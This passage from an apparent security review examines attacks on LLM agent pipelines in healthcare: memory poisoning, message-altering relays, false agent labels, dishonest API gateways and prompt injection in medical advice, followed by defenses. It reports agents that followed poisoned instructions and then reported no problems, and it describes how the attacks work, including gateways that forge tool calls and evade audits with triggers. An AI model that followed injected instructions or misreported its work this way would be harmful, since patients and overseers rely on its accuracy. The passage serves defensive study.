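If the assistant saves the mistaken answer, the error can persist after developers fix the bug. *MSM-Mem* (2026), which proposes a memory for medical agents, warns that one incorrect entry can amplify later errors, and that outdated patient information or a partly matching case can lead to unsafe recommendations. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) examines false facts that a model has invented and then saved. These false facts are often as relevant, novel and recent as correct ones, so a memory that selects entries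 by those qualities will keep and retrieve them.

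## What happens when an agent or gateway in the chain is false?

Memory poisoning relies on false content that a pipeline has stored, but false content can also arrive during the run. An impostor might answer in place of a real component. In step 4 of the clinician's case, for example, a server posing as the knowledge base could return a guideline passage that omits the advice for patients with a penicillin allergy. A relay between genuine components might also alter their messages. The real knowledge base could send the correct passage, and the relay could delete the allergy advice before the orchestrator receives it.

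An impostor and a relay that alters the genuine server's reply can leave the orchestrator with the same text, but different checks are needed to detect them. Checking the sender's credentials would expose an impostor, unless the impostor had stolen them. It might miss a relay, because the genuine server did answer. To detect the alteration, the orchestrator needs a way to confirm that the message it received is the one the server sent.

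Impostors can do well when nothing checks their credentials, as Bappy and colleagues' agent-substitution attack showed.

### Altered messages between genuine agents

Nagaraja and Bahsi use the term agent-in-the-middle for an attacker who replaces or impersonates a tool or agent. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attacker who alters messages. In this second attack, all the agents keep their own instructions and models, and the attacker controls only the messages addressed to one victim agent. The attacker knows the task but not how the agents are connected.

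1. Another agent sends the victim a message, such as a correct analysis of the question.
2. The attacker's own language model intercepts the message and assesses how well its previous instruction worked.
3. It writes a new instruction that fits the victim's role and sends it to the victim.
4. The victim's reply reflects the instruction, and the other agents treat that reply as a colleague's work.

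He and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o agents in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. On multiple-choice science questions, the attacker tried to shift the answer by four letters, such as from A to E. On programming tasks, the attacker tried to add a function that scans the user's files. In a separate test on all the tasks, the attacker tried to make the system refuse to help. The table gives the range of success rates across both frameworks and all the relevant tasks.

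| Structure | How messages travel | Shifted answer | Added function | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Three agents, each passing its work to the next | 77–93% | 95–99% | 85–99% |
| Tree | Pairs of agents confer and report to a parent, and the two parents then confer | 41–52% | 90–95% | 70–94% |
| Complete | Three agents, all in contact with each other | 44–73% | 92–96% | 75–97% |
| Random | Four agents, with new connections for each task | 41–61% | 73–83% | 64–96% |

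The chain was the easiest structure to attack when the goal was a wrong answer, because the last agent received only what the victim agent passed on. In the other structures, agents could receive messages from other agents and object. Discussion gave less protection against attacks that added a function to a program, probably because the program still did its original job.

The attacker's position can matter as much as the structure. On biology questions in AutoGen's complete structure, the attack succeeded 43.9% of the time against the agent that spoke second and 95.3% against the agent that spoke third, slightly higher than the chain's 93.1%. In AutoGen's tree, moving the attack from a child to a parent raised success from 40.7% to 67.4%. Discussion between agents may therefore offer little protection if the attacker controls the messages that reach the last agent to speak.

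The comparison between the tree and the complete structure is uncertain for Camel. In their main results on biology questions, He and colleagues report 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for the complete structure, but they swap the two figures in their later analyses. If the later figures are right, the tree's range for shifted answers is 41–68%.

They also attacked two applications that imitate software companies. MetaGPT, a chain with no correction step, produced the attacker's code in 76% to 100% of tests. ChatDev never did so when the victim agent played the chief executive or chief product officer, but it did in 45% to 69% of tests when the victim agent played the technology chief or programmer, which both take part in writing the code. ChatDev also sets a goal and an expected output for each phase, which leaves less room for an unrelated instruction.

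These results come from older models, and the victim system was more resistant when it used a stronger model. But an answer of E to a question with four options is easy to notice, and a recommendation for a plausible but unsuitable drug might meet less resistance.

### How a claimed identity sways an orchestrator

An attacker may not need to intercept anything if the orchestrator chooses agents by their labels. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with orchestrators that each managed four subagents. One subagent had private instructions to ignore a risk, pursue an attacker's goal or seek more control, while the other three worked for the user. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so only subagents it had authorised could make changes.

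Depending on the task, the labels showed each subagent's model, its tier (frontier or efficient) or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. The labels could be true, false or absent. The researchers built 1,890 tasks from 30 scenarios and ran them on eight models under three agent frameworks (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi). Not every model ran under every framework, so there were 16 combinations of model and framework, which produced 27,826 valid runs.

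When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky subagent's advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates from 48% to 100% across combinations. These figures may rest on few runs, since the benchmark's tally lists only 760 in which a response was still treated as authoritative after evidence had contradicted it. They also don't measure harm. Kimi-K3 acted on the contradicted advice 92% of the time under OpenCode, yet it had the lowest harm score there, 12.6 out of 100.

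False family labels had their largest effect on whom the orchestrator consulted. It obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The effect on actions was smaller: the risky response governed execution in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels.

Mao and colleagues attribute these differences to the labels alone, but their design makes this hard to confirm. Each scenario has 63 tasks, just enough to cover every combination of seven kinds of label, three risky goals and three consultation rules once, so they could not repeat each combination with all four sets of models. Their examples that compare a true label with a false one also change the set of models, so the models may account for some of the effect.

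Consulting more subagents helped only partly. When one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in 25.0%. When all four subagents had replied and some evidence contradicted the risky advice, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterwards.

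The same attack could also have different outcomes depending on the framework. In one scenario, the user asked for a list of saved contacts, but a poisoned memory contained an instruction to replace a phone number whenever an agent read the contacts file. Under OpenCode, with GPT-5.6 Sol as orchestrator, a subagent listed the original numbers and changed nothing. Under Pi, with the same orchestrator, the subagent changed the number before it reported the contacts. Another subagent noticed that the new number looked odd, but the orchestrator kept the first report and no agent restored the file.

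In another scenario, OpenCode had the worse outcome. The user wanted one file made read-only, but a poisoned memory contained an instruction to give everyone write access to a different file. GPT-5.6 Luna was the orchestrator in both runs. Under OpenCode, the subagent assigned to verify the work followed the poisoned instruction and then reported no problems. Under Pi, the orchestrator received reports from all four subagents, one of which contradicted an early claim of success, and the second file remained safe.

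Each example is a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference. No framework had consistently better average harm scores. Both GPT models scored better under Pi, and both Minimax models scored better under OpenCode. The frameworks differed more clearly in how often a safer response reached the orchestrator, which happened in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode, 51.3% under Pi and 20.0% under OpenClaw, although the different choice of models probably contributed.

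In a test with Minimax-M3, proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score from 17.6 to 24.1 under OpenCode and from 20.6 to 23.4 under Pi, with almost no change under OpenClaw. Hiding the labels improved most other measures but slightly raised the harm score under OpenCode and Pi. A credential check can rule out an impostor, but it cannot show that an agent's advice is sound, because a genuine agent can still follow a poisoned document.

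### Why a gateway can read and change everything

The gateway in step 6 of the clinician's case can alter messages despite encryption, because the application's encrypted connection ends there. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request passes through such a gateway.

1. The application opens an encrypted connection to the gateway and sends the request, with a key that the gateway's operator issued.
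2. The gateway decrypts the request and now holds the instructions, the question and any patient records as plain text.
3. It chooses one of its operator's accounts with a provider and attaches that account's key.
4. It opens a separate encrypted connection to the provider and forwards the request.
5. The provider's reply returns to the gateway, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the application.

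The application's connection to the gateway and the gateway's connection to the provider can both be secure against eavesdroppers. The application can verify that it is connected to the gateway, but it has no direct connection to the provider. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces a cryptographic check that would tie the reply the application receives to the one the model generated.

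In the earlier notation, the result was D(M(A(inputs))). With a gateway, it becomes

D(G₂(M(G₁(A(inputs))))),

where G₁ is whatever the gateway does to the request and G₂ is whatever it does to the reply. An honest gateway may convert formats but leaves the content alone. A dishonest one can change the model's context through G₁ or its answer through G₂.

A false gateway can attack in four ways. It can rewrite a tool call, which is the model's request to run a tool. It can replace the name of a software package with that of a malicious lookalike. It can make these changes only to certain requests, such as those containing a chosen keyword, which makes it hard to test because an auditor who never sends the keyword sees only normal replies. It can also copy passwords and keys without changing anything.

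### How many gateways tamper with messages?

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 gateways on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from storefronts hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free gateways from public communities. To detect theft, they used their own Amazon cloud credentials and cryptocurrency key, so any outside use would suggest that the gateway had stolen them.

| Behaviour | Gateways, out of 428 |
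|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used triggers to evade detection | 2 |
| Accessed the planted Amazon credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with the planted key | 1 |

About 2% of the gateways injected code. The true share in this sample may be higher, since some gateways may have waited for a trigger that the researchers never sent. The sample came from informal sellers and free services, so the figure is not an estimate for gateways in general.

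Even a well-meaning gateway operator can expose users by relying on a leaked key or forwarding requests to a poorly secured relay. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up weakly protected decoy relays, which handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already set to approve its actions automatically.

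A more recent study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 gateways that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. It screened 3,332 replies to ordinary coding and setup requests and confirmed no injected code. This is compatible with the earlier result, because if 2.1% of gateways injected code, a random sample of 20 would include no such gateway about 65% of the time. The requests were also harmless and unconnected, so the study could have missed attacks that require a long conversation or a stolen credential.

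Wu and colleagues also asked the 20 gateways factual questions and compared the answers with those from the official interfaces. The answers differed noticeably at seven of the ten gateways that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few gateways, the difference between the two price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The test detects a difference in accuracy but does not identify its cause, which could be a substitute model, altered instructions or changed settings.

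Results also changed over time. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of gateway and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a warning. Four gateways returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had disabled tools, but none did in the second. A single test without warnings is therefore weak evidence of how a gateway will behave a month later.

Five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official interface did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the operators had inflated the count or the gateways had added hidden text to the model's context. In a clinical pipeline, an inflated count would only raise the bill, but hidden text could change the answer.

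### Do altered replies change what agents do?

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed their own gateway between real coding agents and the models to measure whether a dishonest gateway's changes have any effect. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with 400 hand-designed malicious actions.

A reply is r = ⟨r_txt, r_act⟩, where r_txt is the explanation a developer reads and r_act is the set of tool calls the agent runs. The four versions of the attack, where a⁺ is the attacker's tool call and ∥ means "followed by", are as follows.

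| Version | What the gateway delivers |
|---|---|
| Substitution | ⟨empty, a⁺⟩, so the attacker's action replaces the whole reply |
| Addition | ⟨r_txt, r_act ∥ a⁺⟩, so the agent does the real work and the attacker's action |
| Polished | The attacker's action inserted among the real ones, with the explanation rewritten to match |
| Blended | A new reply, generated token by token from a mixture of two sets of probabilities |

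In the blended version, the gateway runs the same model twice in parallel. One copy receives only the task, and the other also receives the provider's reply, the malicious action and an instruction to include it. The gateway samples each token from αp⁺ + (1 − α)p⁻, where p⁻ is the first copy's next-token distribution and p⁺ is the second's. The malicious action then appears in text that reads like the model's normal output. The gateway needs the model's full next-token probabilities to do this, which a reseller of a closed model probably lacks.

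Without extra protection, the defense success rate was 0% for all four agents and all four versions. A list of permitted commands and a review by another language model both reduced the damage, but neither fully prevented it.

This result is more extreme than most for prompt injection, but less surprising. Prompt injection can fail because the model refuses, but a gateway changes the reply after the model has written it, so the model's training to refuse harmful requests offers no protection. The agent's software then runs the tool calls it receives, as it normally would. The experiment shows that these agents had no default way to recognise a forged reply, but not how often real gateways forge them.

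### What carries over to a clinical pipeline

None of these studies tested a healthcare assistant, but a gateway would occupy the same position in one. It could delete the allergy entry from the context sent to the model or change the draft that comes back, and it could limit either change to requests that mention a particular drug. It could also copy patients' records while returning correct answers, and testing the answers would not reveal the copying.

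If the planner runs on a language model, as in openCHA, and its calls use the same gateway, the plan also passes through that gateway. The gateway could then remove the allergy lookup from the task list before the task executor sees it, which would cause task mismanagement.

The results on executed commands apply less well to the clinician's assistant. Xie and colleagues point out that the harm from a forged tool call depends on what the agent's tools can reach, and consider coding agents "the sharpest case". A coding agent can install software and run commands with the developer's permissions. The clinician's assistant only looks up records and displays text, so a forged command would do nothing unless the orchestrator had a tool to run it. An assistant with permission to order tests or change prescriptions would be closer to the coding agents in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

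The clinical pipeline also has a check that the gateway cannot easily defeat. The fixed rule in step 7 uses an allergy list that the orchestrator fetched directly from the healthcare platform, so it would reject a draft if the gateway had changed "avoid amoxicillin" to a recommendation. But the rule checks only allergies, so if a patient had poor kidney function and no allergies, the gateway could raise the dose of amoxicillin and the draft would pass.

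The risk depends on who runs the gateway. A developer who buys cheap access from an unknown reseller may not know where the requests go or how many other relays handle them. A hospital with a direct contract with a model provider may have no outside gateway at all. If it uses one, it knows the operator, can specify how the operator handles patient data, and can take legal action after a breach. The 2% rate of code injection should not be applied to such a service. Liu and colleagues sampled marketplaces and public communities, and Wu and colleagues excluded gateways that required enterprise registration.

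A contract gives the operator reasons to behave well, but the operator still has access to the plain text, as would an intruder or dishonest employee. Some newer gateways address this by handling messages inside protected hardware that the application can verify. Hospitals that run their own gateway avoid an outside operator but depend on the software they install. In March 2026, attackers published two credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. The blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* covers eleven security advisories for the same software. A hospital that buys a finished assistant depends on a gateway that the vendor chose and that their contract may not mention.

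## What could this do to a patient's care?

A skipped allergy lookup, a poisoned memory and a dishonest gateway can all leave the same wrong answer on the clinician's screen: amoxicillin is suitable. For this to harm the patient, the clinician has to accept the answer and prescribe the drug, the later checks have to miss the mistake, and the patient has to react to the drug. Let W be a wrong answer, A the clinician acting on it, M every later check missing it, and H harm to the patient. Then

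P(harm) = P(W) × P(A | W) × P(M | W, A) × P(H | W, A, M).

Each probability is conditional on the earlier events because one alteration can affect several of them. If the orchestrator omits the allergy only from the model's context, prescribing software can still find it in the hospital's record and raise an alert. If the attacker can also edit the record, the alert fails too.

Attack experiments on clinical models measure something close to P(W), and studies of clinicians measure P(A | W). Multiplying their results would not give a rate of harm, because the two groups of studies used different tasks and kinds of error. They also used simulated consultations, exam questions and test readings, so they don't show what would happen to real patients.

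### Four clinical outcomes

Nagaraja and Bahsi name four ways an attacker could intervene in medical procedures. The last two columns of the table show how they apply to the clinician's assistant and to the usual division of work in a hospital.

| Outcome | Example | What the orchestrator could do | What might still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | The assistant misses a stroke, sepsis or cancer, which delays treatment | Leave out an abnormal test result | A clinician who examines the patient or opens the record |
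| Unauthorised procedure | A patient has a scan that nobody approved | Add the order or skip the approval step | The staff who would perform the scan |
| Corrupted medication advice | A patient receives an antibiotic they are allergic to, or an unsafe dose of a heart drug | Omit the allergy or supply an old kidney result | A prescribing alert, a pharmacist or the patient |
| Mixed-up patients | One patient's history leads to tests for another | Use the wrong patient number | Anyone who compares the answer with the right record |

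Nagaraja and Bahsi consider orchestration errors a main cause only of unauthorised procedures. They consider direct prompt injection the easiest way to cause misdiagnosis and corrupt medication advice. They attribute patient mix-ups mainly to poor separation between sessions, with the orchestrator as an indirect cause. An unauthorised procedure usually requires both direct prompt injection and an orchestration error. For example, an injected instruction might call for immediate imaging, and weak control logic would then let the order through without approval.

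An assistant with permission to place orders could also send a patient for an unauthorised procedure, such as a scan, before any clinician has read its answer.

### Can clinical models recognise a false guideline?

In step 4 of the clinician's case, the orchestrator fetches a guideline passage for the model. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell a genuine passage from an altered one. They wrote 500 descriptions of emergency and hospital cases in 12 medical fields, each with the patient's history, medications, allergies and test results. For each case, they paired a guideline passage with a copy that contained one harmful change, such as a missing drug warning or a wrong dose. They labelled the two passages Tool A and Tool B, put them in random order and asked each of 21 models to choose the more trustworthy one,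 which produced 10,500 choices.

The models chose the altered guideline 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, was right in 78.2% of cases and the worst, Mixtral-8×7B, in 44%. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two excerpts as equivalent, sometimes when one had lost a safety warning. Other explanations treated an inserted "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" instruction as a sign of a standardised protocol.

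The order of the excerpts had a larger effect than the choice of model. Accuracy was 82.3% when the genuine guideline came first, but only 36.7% when the altered one did. A simple calculation gives an idea of how little the content mattered. Suppose a model recognises the genuine guideline with probability d, and otherwise chooses by position, picking the first excerpt with probability a. Then

- accuracy with the genuine guideline first = d + (1 − d)a = 0.823;
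- accuracy with the altered guideline first = d + (1 − d)(1 − a) = 0.367.

These equations give d = 0.19 and a = 0.78. Under these assumptions, the content determined only about one choice in five. If a false guideline was already among the search results, an attacker who controlled the order of the sources could therefore benefit without changing any of them.

Omar and colleagues also report that models did worst on the changes most likely to harm patients. The models chose guidelines with missing drug warnings 61.7% of the time and guidelines with deleted allergy information 54.9% of the time, compared with 11.9% for guidelines marked as out of date. However, the totals for the ten types of change add up to 12,002 choices, more than the 10,500 in the study, so the rates for each type are uncertain and the overall result is more reliable.

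An attacker who controls the orchestrator could remove the genuine guideline from the context, so the model might have nothing to compare the false one with. This would make the attack easier than in the experiment. On the other hand, the models in the experiment only chose between two excerpts and never recommended a treatment. A model that chose a guideline without its penicillin warning might still have noticed the patient's allergy and advised against amoxicillin. The models also had to pick one excerpt, whereas a real assistant could reject both or search again.

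### Altered messages between patient and model

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues directly measured a commercial model's recommendations in simulated conversations with a patient. The 12 scenarios ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to oxycodone for a tension headache and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

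Each conversation had six turns. Before the third turn, the researchers added hidden text to the patient's message. For the less dangerous recommendations, they adapted the text to the patient's situation. For the most dangerous ones, the text cited invented studies or guidelines. The attack succeeded if the model made the unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn. In the fifth turn, the patient asked about safety, and the researchers checked whether the recommendation was still there in the sixth.

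The researchers ran each scenario three times on three small models. They then tested three flagship models on the thalidomide scenario only, using a different method. Code in the patient's browser added hidden instructions to the first message, and the conversations ended after four turns.

| Model | Scenarios | Unsafe recommendation | Still present after the safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
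| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 4 of 5 | Not tested |

The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations with the small models, or 94.4%. Without the hidden text, the small models made the unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108 conversations, and the flagship models made it in none of 15. The hidden text therefore caused nearly all the unsafe recommendations.

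The flagship results are imprecise because five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%. The researchers also tested only one scenario. In the one failed attempt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet repeated some of the injected content and then corrected itself.

Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 trials for extremely harmful recommendations and 42 of 45 for highly harmful ones. But they list five extremely harmful scenarios and four highly harmful ones, which would mean 45 and 36 trials, so they appear to have swapped the two results. This makes little difference because the success rates are so similar.

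This is prompt injection rather than an orchestration error under Nagaraja and Bahsi's definitions, and the browser version also involves intercepting a user's traffic. A compromised orchestrator could add the same text, but it could also place that text among the developer's instructions, remove contrary evidence or rewrite the reply. An attack through the orchestrator would probably succeed at least as often against the same models. A hospital assistant might still have protections that these conversations lacked, such as a rule that blocks thalidomide for pregnant patients.

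### Does a team of agents protect the patient?

Some medical systems give a case to several agents in the hope that they will correct one another. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested two such systems by adding a single false passage to the patient's record. MDAgents assigns a case to one clinician agent or to a team, depending on its complexity, while MedAgents has several specialist agents discuss the case until they agree. In one example, a false note citing expert consensus changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive treatment to reassurance.

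The main test used 591 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and eight kinds of false passage. The table shows how many correct answers changed to the attacker's choice, before and after the researchers added a separate check.

| System | Model | Attack success without the check | Attack success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents | Qwen3.8-27B | 26.8% | 3.7% |
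| MedAgents | Qwen3.8-27B | 21.7% | 4.2% |
| Single model | Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents | Llama-3.3-70B | 60.9% | 7.4% |

A team did somewhat better than a single model with Qwen, but worse with Llama. A majority vote corrects mistakes only if the agents make different ones, and here every agent had read the same false passage. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one. An orchestrator that writes the context for all the agents could have the same effect, so this experiment resembles orchestrator control more closely than one in which the attacker starts with a single agent.

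*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in its main test. A GPT-4.1 doctor agent questioned a patient agent, ordered tests and could then consult a specialist agent. When the doctor's diagnosis was least stable, another agent suggested a wrong line of diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 50% to 48%, a difference of one case in 50. In a subset of 25 cases where the diagnosis was unstable in both the patient and specialist conversations, accuracy fell from 60% to between 32% and 48%, depending on the type and timing of the suggestion.

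The subset is small, and its cases were probably easier to influence. Even so, accuracy fell to 32% when the false suggestion came only during the patient conversation, although the doctor could still consult a specialist afterwards. Wrong suggestions also led the doctor to request more tests, so a manipulated assistant could expose a patient to unnecessary procedures even if it eventually reached the right diagnosis.

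### Does a verifying agent restore accuracy?

In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025), four malicious assistant agents all recommended the same wrong treatment to an "AI doctor", such as hydroxyzine instead of lisinopril for high blood pressure. The doctor answered 98% to 100% of the 50 questions incorrectly. When the researchers added a verifier that compared the doctor's prescription with medical guidelines, the doctor answered every question correctly.

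However, the verifier already had the correct answers to the test questions. Its perfect score shows that a system can replace a wrong answer if it has the right one, but a hospital's verifier usually won't have the right answer for a particular patient. The attack results are also weak evidence of how easily the doctor could be persuaded. One version of the doctor was programmed to accept the assistants' consensus, so it was bound to fail. Another reasoned independently but often named the right drug with a different dose, which Bashir and colleagues counted as a successful attack. They report no test without malicious assistants, so some of these mistakes might have occurred anyway.

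Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *MedSentry*. They replaced one of five GPT-4o agents with a malicious agent that invented evidence and claimed that colleagues agreed with it. They then gave the teams harmful medical requests and scored the answers against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The malicious agent reduced the scores by about 3% in teams without a central leader and by 9% to 10% in teams that shared all their messages. Adding an enforcement agent, which gave each member a personality questionnaire, monitored its messages and cut off offenders, brought the scores back to within 0.9% to 2.6% of their original level. The researchers measured whether answers were ethical, so their results do not show whether the enforcement agent restored diagnostic accuracy.

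The check that Sakib and colleagues added is more relevant to clinical decisions, and it ran without access to the correct answers.

1. A small model separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. A second model determines whether any of the judgments in the record support the system's answer. If none do, the answer stands.
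3. Otherwise, a checker compares each judgment with the findings and its own medical knowledge.
4. The system removes the judgments that fail and answers again.

The separation in the first step prevents a false note from serving as evidence for itself. Without it, the expert-consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%. With all the steps in place, accuracy on cases without an attack changed by less than one percentage point.

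The check can also remove correct information. When the researchers added a true note to the record, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89% to 98%, but the check reduced it to 93%. On a harder set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the check lowered it to 52%. This would matter in a hospital, where the record may contain a specialist's correct diagnosis that the checker lacks the knowledge to confirm.

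Attackers still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases when they could see the answer and rewrite their text up to five times. Someone who controls an orchestrator can do both.

The check also depends on the findings being true. Sakib and colleagues state that it cannot detect a false laboratory value, which someone has to verify at the source. It therefore misses several of the simplest orchestration errors, such as an omitted allergy or an outdated kidney result, where the wrong advice agrees with the record that the checker receives.

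### Would a clinician notice?

Clinicians may accept a wrong recommendation even when the evidence against it is in front of them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists categorized the mammograms correctly.

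| Experience | Correct without a wrong suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. They could see the mammogram, but a clinician who asks about amoxicillin might have to open another part of the record to find the allergy, which makes the error easier to miss.

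The experiment did not involve a language model, and its suggestions were wrong unusually often. An attacker who altered only a few answers would give clinicians less reason to be suspicious. But a clinician who knows the patient may have information the radiologists lacked, for example from an earlier conversation about the allergy.

Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who diagnosed significantly less accurately with wrong AI advice than without AI. The review does not give the size of the drop. It also reports that people defer to an AI system more when its answer is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the clinician's assistant, the orchestrator supplies the sources shown beside the answer, so a compromised orchestrator could also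 supply a false explanation.

But doctors do not always adopt a model's answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. If those with access had copied its answers, they should have scored much better.

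This suggests that P(A | W) may be well below 1, but the trial did not deliberately give physicians wrong advice, and physicians who ignore good advice will not necessarily reject bad advice. The physicians spent almost nine minutes on each case, and clinicians with less time might rely on the model more. In a randomised simulation of live consultations, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found signs that physicians relied too much on a model that made suggestions while they were still questioning the patient.

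### Pharmacists, alerts and patients

A prescription for amoxicillin would usually go through further checks. The prescribing software might raise an alert, a pharmacist might question the order, or the patient might mention the allergy. These checks can work even if the orchestrator is compromised, as long as they use information from another source. A pharmacist who opens the patient's record can find the allergy that the orchestrator left out. But a pharmacist who sees only an ordinary dose of amoxicillin has no reason to suspect that it was based on a two-year-old kidney result.

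The patient also needs another source of information. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the unsafe recommendation remained in 75 of 108 conversations after the patient asked the model about safety. Asking a pharmacist would have been a better test of the advice, because the hidden text could not affect the pharmacist's answer.

Checks on prescriptions are also less useful when the wrong advice is to do nothing. If an assistant recommends only reassurance for a newborn who needs preventive HIV treatment, there may be no order for software or a pharmacist to check. Safeguards already miss many diagnostic errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States.

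None of the attack experiments included a pharmacist or a prescribing alert, so they don't measure how many wrong orders would reach a patient. The 94.4% success rate in Lee and colleagues' main experiment could lead to few injuries in a hospital where later checks stopped nearly every wrong order. The same rate would be much more dangerous in an app for patients who act on the advice themselves, for example by taking red ginseng, which they can buy without a prescription.

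*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a clinician approve any change to a medication list or patient record before the system makes it. The paper does not report how often clinicians would reject a harmful change. Requiring approval would prevent an assistant from ordering a scan on its own, but the clinician needs accurate information to decide. If the orchestrator writes the summary on the approval screen, it can leave out the allergy there as well.

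## Which defenses stop a manipulated pipeline, and what do they leave open?

A compromised orchestrator can give the same false record to the model, the final checks and the clinician, so most preventive controls act earlier in the pipeline. Nagaraja and Bahsi group controls by the stage of the attack that each one obstructs. Stronger authentication makes the orchestrator harder to reach, while lists of permitted tasks and consistency checks on the workflow make it harder to misuse once an attacker is inside. Narrower access to patient data limits the damage. Nagaraja and Bahsi place these controls on their attack trees but don't test them on a running assistant.

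### What each control blocks

Several controls use digital signatures. The sender computes a signature from a message and a private key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature proves which key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true.

| Control | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
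|---|---|---|
| Signed plans and workflow files | Someone replaces a stored workflow, plan or chat template | The planner writes a bad plan and signs it |
| Mutual authentication between services | An impostor poses as the knowledge base, or a stranger starts tasks | The real knowledge base returns false data |
| Separate memories with write permissions | One user plants text that another user's session reads | An agent with permission saves a false record |
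| List of permitted tasks | A new task exports the patient's record | The orchestrator skips a permitted task or runs it on the wrong patient |
| Enforced task order | The answer appears before the allergy lookup has run | The lookup runs but returns a false result |
| Integrity checks at hand-offs | Someone changes a result between two steps | The result was already false at the earlier step |
| Signed agent responses | A relay or another agent forges a reply | The real agent repeats an attacker's text |

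Signing workflow files would have blocked attacks through the Langflow flaw that let callers replace a public flow with their own, provided the server checked for the developer's signature before building the flow. Signing would also keep out altered chat templates if the hospital accepted only the model developer's signature, and not that of whoever last uploaded the file.

Plans that a model writes during the run are harder to protect. The orchestrator can sign each plan when the planner produces it, so nobody can edit the stored copy unnoticed. This would have exposed the false steps that researchers added to Agent-E's stored plan. But if a poisoned web page has already influenced the planner, the orchestrator signs the attacker's plan.

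Mutual authentication requires both ends of a connection to prove their identity, whereas on the ordinary web usually only the server does. It would expose a server posing as the knowledge base, but not a dishonest gateway, which has a valid identity of its own.

Giving each user a separate memory would have kept MINJA's false records away from other users. Write permissions alone would not have stopped it, because the agent that wrote the false records had permission to write them. A stricter scheme would reserve certain fields for one source. If only the healthcare platform could write to the allergy field, a note the model saved could never count as an allergy result.

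Signed responses have a similar weakness against control-flow hijacking. In that attack, the real file-reading agent sent the orchestrator the false error message, so the signature would have been valid. The orchestrator would be safer if it took each task's status, in a fixed format, from the program that ran the task instead of from an agent's text.

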